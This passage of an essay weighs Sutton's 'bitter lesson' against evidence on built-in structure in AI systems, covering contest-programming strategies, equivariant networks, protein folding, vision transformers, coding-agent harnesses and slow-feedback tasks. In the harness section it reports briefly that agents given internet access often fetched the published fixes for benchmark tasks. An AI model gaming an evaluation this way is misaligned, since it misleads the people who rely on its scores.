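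Something similar happened to capsule networks, a 2017 vision design with built-in structure to help it handle rotated objects and the way parts form a whole. Hooker reports that the new operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the accelerators that everyone else was using. No one knows whether capsule networks would have won on suitable hardware, and Hooker admits that such counterfactuals are hard to test. In Hippke's results, by contrast, Leela Chess Zero's neural network needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach the same rating on a 1990s PC, so the hand-written evaluation would have been the better choice on those machines.

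Specialised chips may make the effect stronger. At the time of Hooker's essay, a new chip took two to three years and \$30–80 million to develop, so manufacturers designed for methods that already had many users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that transformers could crowd out text diffusion, another way of generating text, because the hardware suits transformers better. Saphra and colleagues are more hopeful. They recommend that researchers write software for kinds of chip not yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them. A component that is inefficient only because it runs badly on today's chips could become efficient on different ones, but its developers would first have to persuade somebody to make those chips.

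## Controlled comparisons of built-in and learned structure

Few experiments vary only the amount of structure that people build into a system. Developers who remove a hand-designed part have usually also trained a better model by then, and networks with more built-in structure tend to differ in other ways from the networks they are compared with. The strength of the evidence from each comparison depends mostly on these confounds.

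### Contest programming: o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of the company's systems on programming contest problems. A computer can grade each solution by checking whether the program gives the right output on hidden test inputs within a time limit. For o1-ioi, people designed an elaborate test-time strategy, a procedure for generating, checking and choosing answers after training. The later model, o3, did almost all of this work itself.

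o1-ioi started from o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI gave it further training on programming problems and built the strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The olympiad has six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. Each problem is divided into subtasks. An easy subtask might promise a map with at most ten cities, and a hard one might allow 200,000. The strategy had five steps:

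1. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It also wrote programs that produce random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. The strategy kept 256 inputs that passed at least 75% of these checks.
3. The strategy ran every candidate on the 256 inputs and put candidates that always gave the same outputs into one cluster. Such programs are probably equivalent, so submitting two of them would waste an attempt.
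4. It ranked the candidates using a learned scoring function, their errors on the generated tests and their failures on the public examples. A cluster's score was the average of its members' scores, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. A random search over past olympiads set the size of the penalties.
5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

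Any contestant could follow these steps. They use knowledge of how the olympiad awards points, but not of graphs, sorting or any other problem topic.

OpenAI also tested the systems on simulated contests from the website Codeforces, whose ratings work much like Elo ratings.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, no strategy | 1807 | 93rd |
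| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The full strategy added 407 points, but 285 of them came from its simplest rule, which rejects any program that fails the examples printed with the problem. Clustering, generated tests and reranking added the other 122. o3 scored 510 points higher than the system using the full strategy.

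At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the human field. Submitting fifty randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the same system scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. The system had already generated the good programs, but the strategy recovered only a little over a quarter of the points that random selection missed.

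OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem from the complete problem statement. OpenAI still used a hand-written rule to choose among them, but a very simple one that picked the 50 programs on which o3 had spent the most computation.

The main confound is that o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, so the model and the strategy changed together. The olympiad run also used a later version of o3 than the Codeforces run, with more recent training data, though all of it predated the contest. The most useful additional run would be o3 with o1-ioi's strategy, to show whether the strategy still helped, had no effect or hurt. The existing runs show that better training improved results more than the strategy did. The extra training also helped on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks where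 the strategy couldn't help. o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points on these tasks, and neither model used a special strategy.

o3 also learned to check its own work in a way that resembles the designed strategy. When a fast solution is hard to verify, it often writes a second program that simply tries every possibility. The second program is too slow to submit but easy to get right. o3 then runs both programs on small inputs and looks for disagreements. One of these tests, which OpenAI published, is about twenty lines of ordinary Python, so the learned replacement for a readable component is in this case readable too. It is less predictable, though. o1-ioi always ran its tests because people had written the procedure that way, and nobody specified when o3 should run one.

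### Nvidia's specialised pipeline

A 2026 result suggests that o3 did not make designed strategies obsolete. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, September 2026) describes an Nvidia system that used such strategies and scored 535.4 points on the 2026 olympiad problems, above the best human score of 498.27 and the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. The team ran the system during the contest under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, although the organisers did not supervise it.

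The pipeline has a trained part and a designed part. The team collected 22,000 contest problems and trained its models to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. It then built a loop called GenCorrect around the models. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and GenCorrect submits ten that differ as much as possible. The next round starts from the submitted programs' subtask scores and three of the earlier programs. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. GenCorrect lets the model decide which subtask to work on, whereas o1-ioi's strategy split problems into subtasks.

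On the 2025 olympiad, Nvidia's 30-billion-weight model scored 130 points at first, 280 after imitation, 291 after reinforcement learning and 468 with the GenCorrect loop. Adding GenCorrect raised a 550-billion-weight model's score from 304 to 502, a gain of 198 points, compared with 177 for the smaller model. If the loop mainly made up for a weak model, it should have helped the large one less.

Much of this gain comes from trying many times. With no limit on submissions, taking the best of 200 programs for every subtask would have scored 461 with the small model and 505 with the large one. GenCorrect gets about the same result from 50 submissions, though it may write 1,000 programs.

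For the live contest, the team enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs and had the model write test generators, validators and a ranking script, much as in o1-ioi's strategy. The standard loop later averaged 521.72 on the same problems over five runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls inside that range, so these changes had no detectable effect.

The value of the specialised training is also uncertain. When each model wrote a single program, GLM-5.2, a general model that anyone can download, scored 66.0% of the available points on the 2025 olympiad. Nvidia's large specialised model scored 50.7%, or 59.4% after training on solutions that GLM-5.2 had written. Ficek and colleagues compare their models only with others whose weights are public. They do not report running GLM-5.2 inside GenCorrect, and a good general model in the same loop might have done as well or better.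 The live run also used up to 760 of Nvidia's newest chips.

Both olympiad strategies are forms of search, one of Sutton's two general methods, so Nvidia's score does little to refute his argument. The score is evidence that a readable, human-written strategy built around a strong opaque model was still useful in 2026.

### Mathematics contests

In mathematics, general systems replaced purpose-built ones within a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a hand-built engine that applies rules of geometric deduction.

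In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. An experimental general model from OpenAI also scored 35. Nobody had to build a geometry engine or translate the problems, but the comparison is inexact because the problems were different, the models were a year newer, and Google had given Gemini a curated set of worked solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems.

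Leaving out Lean also meant that experts had to read and grade the 2025 proofs, a disadvantage the scores don't reflect. When Lean accepts a proof, the proof is correct no matter how opaque the system that found it, provided that people stated the problem correctly. The proof checker is a rare example of a well-understood component whose main value is making an opaque component trustworthy.

### The older view: design shifts the curve but not its slope

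Contest scores provide little evidence about how the value of built-in structure changes with scale. To measure this, researchers train each design at many sizes and compare the scaling exponents, which determine whether a design's proportional advantage stays constant, grows or shrinks.

For years, the standard reference on this was a study from the Chinese company Baidu. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, spent about 50 years of GPU time training networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on ever larger shares of their data sets. In every field, error fell as a power of the amount of data. Where the team compared two designs, the exponents were almost the same:

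- For predicting words, LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, which pass information along the text in quite different ways, both had an exponent of about 0.066.
- For speech, two systems with different encoders and decoders both had an exponent of about 0.30.
- For predicting characters, two training procedures gave 0.094 and 0.095, with one simply about 5% better throughout.

The team concluded that they "have yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent." This would mean that researchers can compare designs on small data sets, because the better design would keep the same proportional advantage as the data grows.

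The study's evidence was narrower than its conclusion. Both word-prediction designs were recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. The image experiments used a single family of convolutional networks, so they couldn't show whether building in less would have changed the exponent. The study also measured error against data rather than compute. Gundlach and colleagues' later experiments contradict the conclusion, because transformers had a better exponent than LSTMs, but the transformer also has less built-in structure of the kind Sutton objects to than the LSTM does. A sharper test would vary only whether one piece of true knowledge about a task is built in.

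### Two tests of built-in symmetry

Symmetry is the best candidate, because in physics it is often exact, and because Sutton names it among the things researchers should stop building in. If someone rotates a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and otherwise stay the same. A network $f$ is equivariant if this holds for every rotation $g$ and every input $x$:

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

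Designers can guarantee that a network respects rotational symmetry by allowing only operations that preserve it, such as adding two vectors or multiplying a vector by a length. The alternative is data augmentation, in which an ordinary network is trained on randomly rotated copies of its examples until it has learned the symmetry approximately. A guaranteed symmetry is understood in a strong sense, because people can be certain of it without examining the weights, though it explains nothing else about what the network does.

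An equivariant network keeps information about direction and rotates it along with the input, whereas the symmetry constraint that hurt larger Go networks discarded it.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar layout on simulated solid objects that fall and collide. Given the objects at two moments, each network predicts where every corner of their surfaces will be at the next. The training budgets ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations.

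When data was scarce, the equivariant network did much better than a plain transformer. Augmentation closed this gap, provided that training went over the same examples thousands of times. People usually cite this result against equivariance. But when data was plentiful, the transformer saw each example only once and augmentation made no difference. The equivariant network then had about half the transformer's error at every compute budget tested. Based on the fitted curves, the plain transformer needs about twelve times the compute to match it.

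The exponents for compute were 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, a difference within the margin of error. If the difference is real, the ordinary transformer would overtake the equivariant one at around $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study. That is too far to extrapolate reliably, so the experiment provides little evidence about which model would ultimately perform better.

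Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a much larger effect. They trained four network designs on up to 34 million molecular samples to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which otherwise takes a computationally intensive quantum calculation. All four are message-passing networks, in which each atom repeatedly updates its state using information from other atoms. The first has no rotational symmetry built in. The second, MC-EGNN, passes ordinary vectors along with the messages. The third, GemNet-OC, uses distances and also angles among up to four atoms. The fourth, eSEN, uses mathematical objects that describe more detailed directional patterns than a single vector can.

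The next table puts the exponents from both studies side by side. A larger number means that error falls faster.

| Study | Network | Exponent for training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | Ordinary transformer | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.268 |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Equivariant transformer | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.236 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 |
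| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | MC-EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 |
| Ngo and Ravanbakhsh | eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 |

In the molecular experiment, ten times the compute lowers the unconstrained network's error by 28% and eSEN's by 60%. With $10^{16}$ operations, eSEN reaches an error that the unconstrained network would need nearly 500 times as much compute to match, if its error keeps falling at the same rate. eSEN's built-in structure becomes more valuable with scale, which is the opposite of what Sutton predicted.

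### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is visible in the exponents for data and model size. If developers divide compute between model size and training data in the best way, the exponent for compute is

$$\gamma=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent for model size and $\beta$ the one for data. In both studies, symmetry roughly doubled the data exponent or better. In the molecular study it also raised the exponent for model size, from 0.28 to 0.82, so $\gamma$ rose steeply. In the collision study it lowered the exponent for model size from 0.91 to 0.35, and the two changes nearly cancelled.

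A suggestion from Brehmer and colleagues could explain this. Their equivariant network can represent free flight and gravity with very few weights, so even a small model does well. Further progress depends on detecting collisions precisely, which takes a lot of ordinary computation that symmetry does little to simplify. Forces between atoms depend on geometry throughout, so a richer geometric description may help more there. This explanation is a guess, because no one has run both sets of networks on both tasks.

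The ordinary networks also differ. A transformer lets every part of the scene influence every other part. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had wanted to include plain transformers, but training became unstable at larger sizes. Their unconstrained message-passing network got worse with more layers, a known problem with such networks, while the equivariant ones kept improving up to 12 or 16 layers. Some of the gap could therefore come from a weak baseline. GemNet-OC works only with quantities that don't change under rotation, yet it scales better than MC-EGNN, which tracks directions. The number of atoms each message can describe also seems to matter, so symmetry isn't the only thing that varies in the table.

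One of their checks partly addresses this objection. Allowing finer directional patterns within eSEN itself improved the exponent. Two other experiments tested whether an ordinary network could get the same benefit by learning the symmetry. Penalising it for inconsistent answers on five rotated copies of every molecule left its compute exponent unchanged and multiplied the training compute by six. Training it on 1% of the data for 100 passes with augmentation prevented overfitting, but the exponent stayed at about 0.14 and the gap to eSEN kept widening.

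The study's most serious limit is its scale, because every model had to fit in the memory of a single 40-gigabyte GPU. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also set the error floor to zero for every design, and a floor that only shows up at larger scale could bend any of the lines. They did not pretrain the models to remove noise from molecules, a method that has worked well for a prominent non-equivariant model.

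Hardware affects the two results differently. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, with the equivariant code using the GPU less efficiently. A twelvefold saving in operations may therefore save little training time. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured GPU-hours on identical machines, and the networks with more geometry still had the steeper curves.

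In both comparisons, even the network with less built-in structure had some built-in knowledge. Brehmer and colleagues' ordinary transformer had attention heads confined to single objects, and its output stage moved each object as a rigid whole, which improved results substantially. Both of their networks also treated the pieces of a scene as an unordered set, which is another symmetry. The experiments compare networks with some built-in knowledge to networks with slightly more, so they can't show what a network with none would have needed.

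### Protein folding after AlphaFold 2

The best-known example of developers dropping built-in symmetry comes from protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won the field's blind prediction contest in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and had a lot of biology and geometry built in. It compared the sequence with those of related proteins, because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. It refined its estimate for each pair of amino acids by considering the pair together with other amino acids, since the distances between any three have to form a triangle. Its last stage positioned rigid pieces of the chain in a way that respected rotational symmetry.

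In 2024, AlphaFold 3 replaced that last stage with a diffusion model, the type of network used to generate images. The diffusion model starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. Its developers trained it on randomly rotated examples instead of building in rotational symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues list AlphaFold 3 among the influential systems whose developers saw no benefit from equivariance.

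The task also changed, so this was not a controlled test. AlphaFold 3 had to handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules as well as proteins, and AlphaFold 2's rigid pieces were designed for amino acids. AlphaFold 3 kept the triangle step and a reduced version of the comparison with related proteins. Its predictions followed some physical constraints less reliably. Many molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and in one benchmark of proteins with drug-like molecules, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness.

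Apple's SimpleFold (2025) went further and removed the triangle step and the related proteins, leaving mostly standard transformer layers. It came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy on common tests. But nearly all of its roughly nine million training structures were predictions by earlier systems, including AlphaFold 2, so some of the geometry that people had built into AlphaFold 2 reached SimpleFold through its training data. SimpleFold is therefore good evidence that a finished system can work without the built-in parts, but only weak evidence that the field could have reached this point without ever building them.

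### Vision transformers and the return of convolution

In 2020 Google researchers tested whether a vision system needs the symmetry that convolution builds in. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them like the words of a sentence. It has to learn nearly everything about how the patches relate. When trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on about 300 million pictures, it was more accurate than convolutional networks, and it needed only a quarter to half as much compute to match their accuracy.

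The most informative part of the study compares plain transformers with hybrids that have convolutional first layers and a transformer on top. The hybrids were slightly better with small amounts of compute, but the difference vanished with large amounts. The knowledge built into the convolutional layers lost its value as compute grew, as Sutton expects, but it did no harm.

Supporters of convolution replied that the older networks had other disadvantages. In 2022 researchers at Meta and Berkeley took a standard convolutional network that scored 76.1% on ImageNet and retrained it with the methods then used for transformers. Retraining alone raised its score to 78.8%. After they also copied the transformer's proportions and several of its details, it reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a transformer of similar size. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about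 four billion labelled pictures. The best reached 90.4% on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers with similar compute budgets.

Convolution therefore seems to hurt performance little or not at all, even at that scale. At least part of the original gap came from better training methods unrelated to convolution. A researcher who looked only at the 2020 results would have overestimated how much the built-in knowledge hurt.

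### Hand-written workflows for coding agents

Since 2025, much of the hand-designed structure around language models has been in coding agents. The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools, runs its commands and controls how much of the history it receives. Programmers can read and change every line of the harness, but not the model's weights. Many also write workflows that have the model plan first, write tests or pass its work to a reviewer.

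Zmiev (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, applies Sutton's lesson to this layer: "For every AI workflow we define, the next model makes it useless." This is a programmer's opinion, and part of the evidence for it is weak. Zmiev says that a nearly bare harness called mini-SWE-agent matched or beat full commercial products on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks. But Epoch AI reports that every current entry on the DeepSWE leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent, so it provides no comparison between harnesses.

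In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Anthropic's Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens with every step and adds special tools for searching and editing files. The third harness, OpenCode, falls between the two. The tasks were real software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and the agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, 71% of the attempts by two of the model families fetched the published fix.

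Averaged over the four models that ran on the larger task set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the test, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

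The choice of harness made a real difference for particular models. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. With one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for no detectable gain.

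Other comparisons have found much larger gaps. Liu and Han cite one with a spread of 27.4 points, but in that study the same harness scored 19.1% or 73.4% depending on how well the researchers had connected it to the benchmark. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses with nearly identical instructions and found gaps of 0 to 8 points. Each harness ran only once, so chance could explain most of that difference.

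None of this quite tests what Zmiev criticizes. *Pairing Matters* (2026) separates harnesses in which the model chooses each next action from those that move it through fixed stages. It puts OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent in the first group, and Claude Code belongs there too. Liu and Han's result shows that extra tools and instructions add little on average when the model chooses its own actions, but it doesn't show how much a rigid sequence of stages would hurt performance.

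Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on single components in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built one harness and tested it with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and one Mistral model, switching parts of the harness on and off. The planning tool makes the model keep a written task list. In the last column of the table, the model has a command line but no special tools for files.

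| Model (billions of weights) | SWE-bench tasks solved, full harness | Without planning tool | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 (30) | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron 3 (120) | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron 3 (550) | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128) | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

Within the Nemotron family, the results look like a small example of Sutton's pattern. The file tools more than double the smallest model's score, make little difference to the middle model's and slightly lower the largest model's. The largest model also costs less than half as much to run without them. When the tools were removed, the smallest model kept calling them. The largest could combine several operations in one command, so separate tools only slowed it down.

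The Mistral model is an exception to this pattern. It was the strongest of the four with the full harness, but lost 23 points without the file tools. On a second benchmark of command-line tasks, it did slightly better without them. Whether a model needs a given tool depends on the task and how it was trained, as well as on its strength. Planning also remained somewhat useful for the largest Nemotron model, because it cut the cost by about 30%, mostly by stopping the model from rechecking finished work. The score fell by two points, which could be due to chance.

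One hand-designed part remained important for every model. When the history outgrows the model's memory, the harness can shorten or summarise old outputs. This raised the average SWE-bench score by 35.7 points with room for 32,000 tokens, but by only 2.7 points with room for 128,000. At the smaller size, most runs without it ended before the model had fixed anything. This component compensates for a hardware limit, so it loses value as memory grows. GenCorrect's large gains have a similar explanation. It gives the model a grader's scores and hundreds of further attempts, which the model could not get through skill alone.

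Strong models may therefore lose little performance in a simple harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, includes a harness of about 90 lines and conjectures, without testing it, that a leading model would do as well in it as in mini-SWE-agent. Other work, such as *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), starts from a bare harness and evolves the rest automatically.

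Zmiev's other main piece of evidence is an experiment on written instructions. For *agentic testing* (2026), Dan Luu asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a program for the Zstd compression format. Luu tried 26 versions of the prompt, most naming a testing technique or tool, along with four longer sets of instructions. Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted a run as a success only if it passed every hidden test. The prompt with no additional instructions did well above average. Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests before the code, and the popular ready-made instructions both did poorly.

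Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking. The agents rarely used the techniques as an expert would. When asked to use Verus, a tool for proving that code is correct, they proved trivial facts about arithmetic but did not prove the program itself correct. With QuickCheck, which tests general properties on random inputs, 63 of 160 runs checked only one property. In most runs, the agents wrote their usual tests and added a token use of the named tool. The experiment therefore measured the effect of naming a method to a model that applies it badly, not the value of the method itself. Luu's own instructions, which steered the model away from specific bad habits, did reasonably well.

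## Tasks where built-in knowledge still pays

Sutton drew his lesson from chess, Go, speech and vision, and he might have drawn a different one from other tasks. This objection is testable because, if it is right, built-in knowledge should remain useful on tasks people already know how to do exactly, tasks with slow feedback or scarce data, and tasks whose conditions change after training.

### Calculators, operating systems and factoring

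Nielsen's counterexamples were operating systems, pocket calculators and the factoring of large integers. He guessed that it would be decades, if ever, before people routinely built things like operating systems and calculators with deep learning.

One reply is that people can specify these tasks fully, whereas nobody can write down what a cat looks like. A full specification can cover the goal, the method or both. For a calculator, people can state both. The school procedure for addition is exact and takes a few operations per digit, so a learned system could not be more accurate. For factoring, people can state the goal in a line, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them, but finding good methods took decades of mathematics. Factoring a 250-digit number by trying every possible divisor could take around $10^{125}$ divisions. In 2020 a team factored such a number with the number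 field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990. The computation took about 2,700 years of processor-core time, or roughly $10^{20}$ clock cycles. If the price of compute halved every two years, hardware progress would take about 700 years to reduce the cost by the same ratio.

A precise goal doesn't always protect hand-built methods, though. A mathematical proof must meet a standard so exact that a computer can check it, yet in 2026 general AI systems solved long-standing open problems. That precision probably helped them, because they could test their attempts without waiting for a person.

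Software is a more mixed case. Language models now write a lot of new code, and if writing the code counts as doing the task, this happened much sooner than Nielsen expected. But they write ordinary programs, so the general method has taken over part of the programmer's job without changing the kind of component that results. An operating system still consists of explicit instructions even if a model wrote some of them, and nobody replaces a calculator's adding circuit with a neural network.

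*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* observes that Sutton's own cases, such as chess and transcription, are easy to score and to represent as data. Most companies struggle even to define what they want from a process, and a system trained on a poor measure may learn to exploit it. However, people who write rules by hand also need a goal, so a vague goal is a problem for both approaches.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposes a more specific test (quoted in Willison, 2025). A network can practise a task if it can start over after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score. In much of science and engineering, it is hard to make enough attempts.

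### When every answer takes an hour to check

Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, argue that slow feedback will limit purely data-driven methods. FIL stands for "feedback information loop", the time a system waits for a verdict on its answer. If each check takes time $t$, the whole project has time $B$, and $k$ checks can run in parallel, the number of checks available is

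$$M=\frac{kB}{t}$$

AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games in its three-day run, and Rozanov and colleagues use a million checks as a low estimate of what such methods need. A million checks run one after another take 12 days if each lasts a second, 114 years if each lasts an hour, and over 2,700 years if each lasts a day.

If a fraction $p$ of a system's proposals are good enough, and the proposals are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

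$$P=1-(1-p)^M$$

Suppose one proposal in 10,000 works and a laboratory runs one check at a time for a year. If each check takes an hour, the laboratory can test 8,760 proposals and has a 58% chance of finding at least one that works. If each check takes a week, it can test only 52, and its chance falls to 0.5%. To get back to 58%, it would need proposals good enough that about one in 60 works, and built-in knowledge is one way to improve them that much.

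The 114-year figure assumes $k=1$. With 1,000 checks running in parallel, the same million checks take 42 days. This weakens the claim that slow feedback is a fundamental limit, although parallel checks are expensive if each needs its own chemistry bench, and they don't help when each experiment has to build on the result of the last.

Data from past experiments can also replace new experiments. Rozanov and colleagues count protein folding among the tasks that give feedback in under a second, because a program can compare its prediction with a stored structure. Determining that structure in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind could train AlphaFold 2 without waiting for such experiments because biologists around the world had already spent about half a century doing them, many in parallel, and adding the structures to a public archive.

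Simulators are another possible answer. Rozanov and colleagues object that a learned simulator also needs training data and never quite matches reality. A simulator based on known physics needs less data, but it builds human knowledge into the training environment instead of the learner.

### Writing programs for graphics chips

Rozanov and colleagues tested their argument on the 100 tasks in the easiest level of KernelBench, where a model writes small programs, called kernels, for a graphics chip. They say each check takes 2 to 30 minutes because a computer has to compile, run and time the program.

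In the baseline, called iterative refinement, a model writes a program, sees the errors and timings, and tries again. The team kept everything else the same and added expert advice for whichever stage the program had failed: compiling, running, giving the right answer, running faster than the standard version, or running twice as fast. The table shows the share of tasks for which each model wrote a correct program. The two "Coder" models had extra training on code.

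| Model | Refinement only | With expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 22% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 18% | 20% |
| Devstral-2512 | 9% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21% | 33% |

The advice helped all six models in the main test. It did less for speed, where only one model improved by a statistically significant amount. It added only one or two points for the two Coder models. Advice raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 2% to 12%, but the code-trained version reached 22% without any. Rozanov and colleagues say this supports their view that built-in knowledge matters most when data is short. Sutton would also predict this result, since more training made the knowledge nearly useless.

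The experiment didn't vary feedback time, so it can't show that slow feedback made the advice useful. To test that, researchers would have to give the same models different numbers of checks on the same tasks and see whether the advice helps more when there are fewer checks.

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, took the opposite approach in *CUDA Agent* and trained a model on the task at large scale. They generated 6,000 practice problems and trained the model by reinforcement learning for 150 steps with a batch size of 1,024, using 128 graphics chips to test and time its programs in parallel. The trained model wrote correct programs for all 100 of the tasks that Rozanov and colleagues used. Much of the difference comes from the starting point, because the model already scored 90% before this training when it could test and revise its work over up to 200 turns.

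The effect of the training is clearer in the programs' speed. PyTorch, the library researchers use to build most networks, has a compiler that uses rules written by engineers to speed up programs. The model's programs were correct and clearly faster than the compiler's on 27% of 250 tasks at three levels before training, and on 97% after. The lead was largest on tasks that chain several operations, where the best program often merges steps in ways the compiler's rules do not cover. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which describes another model trained to write such programs, reports that compiled code leaves less room for improvement than uncompiled code.

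CUDA Agent still relied on some human knowledge. Its developers gave the model a written procedure: measure the original program, write a replacement, test it, and repeat until it beats the compiler by at least 5%. They also rewarded the model in stages, for a correct program, for one faster than the uncompiled version, and for one that also beat the compiled version. When they rewarded raw speed instead, the share of programs that beat the compiler fell from 97% to 60%. These stages resemble the ones Rozanov and colleagues used but contain almost nothing about how graphics chips work, which the model learned itself.

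### Scarce data and exact symmetries

In chemistry, an experiment may yield only a few dozen measurements. *How to do impactful research in artificial intelligence for chemistry* (Cheng, Ser and colleagues, 2024) states that expert descriptors predict well from small data sets and generalise well beyond them, whereas learned representations typically need a lot of data. An expert descriptor is a number that summarises what chemists know about part of a molecule. In 1937 Louis Hammett used data from earlier experiments to fit numbers for how strongly various groups of atoms affect the reactions of a carbon ring they are attached to. A model given these numbers doesn't have to rediscover the effects, so a descriptor is partly a compact way to reuse old data.

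Cheng and colleagues are summarising a field here, and they also report that learned representations gave the best results on some standard prediction tasks. Descriptors may therefore keep their advantage only while data are scarce. That could be a long time in much of chemistry, because new measurements are expensive.

Some problems in physics may need built-in knowledge even when a computer can generate the data. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who called lattice field theory nearly "hopeless with traditional deep learning" unless people build in its symmetries. Physicists use this theory to calculate how quarks and the particles that bind them behave on a grid representing space and time. An internal frame of reference can change separately at every grid point without affecting anything measurable. Even with two choices per point, a typical state on a grid of 16 points in each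 of four dimensions has more than $10^{19{,}000}$ equivalent descriptions. Training on transformed copies could never cover more than a tiny fraction of them. For a molecule, by comparison, three angles describe every possible rotation.

Cranmer was reporting experience, not a measurement, and he put a question mark after his suggestion that the extra data and compute might grow exponentially. But the size of the symmetry makes his claim plausible, and the claim fits the results for the molecular networks whose built-in symmetry became more valuable with scale. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind replied that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. He gave protein folding as one example of combining knowledge with learning, but DeepMind later dropped the built-in rotational symmetry there, so even knowledge that people can express exactly is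 not always worth building in.

### When conditions drift

A learned system relies on the future resembling its training data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built hundreds of diagnostic tools, and some learned to recognise hospital tags or the word "portable" on an X-ray instead of signs of disease. Such clues can fail at another hospital. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that simple models that encode expert knowledge beat large learned ones when conditions change, as in medicine and finance, and that the bitter lesson holds only when conditions are stable.

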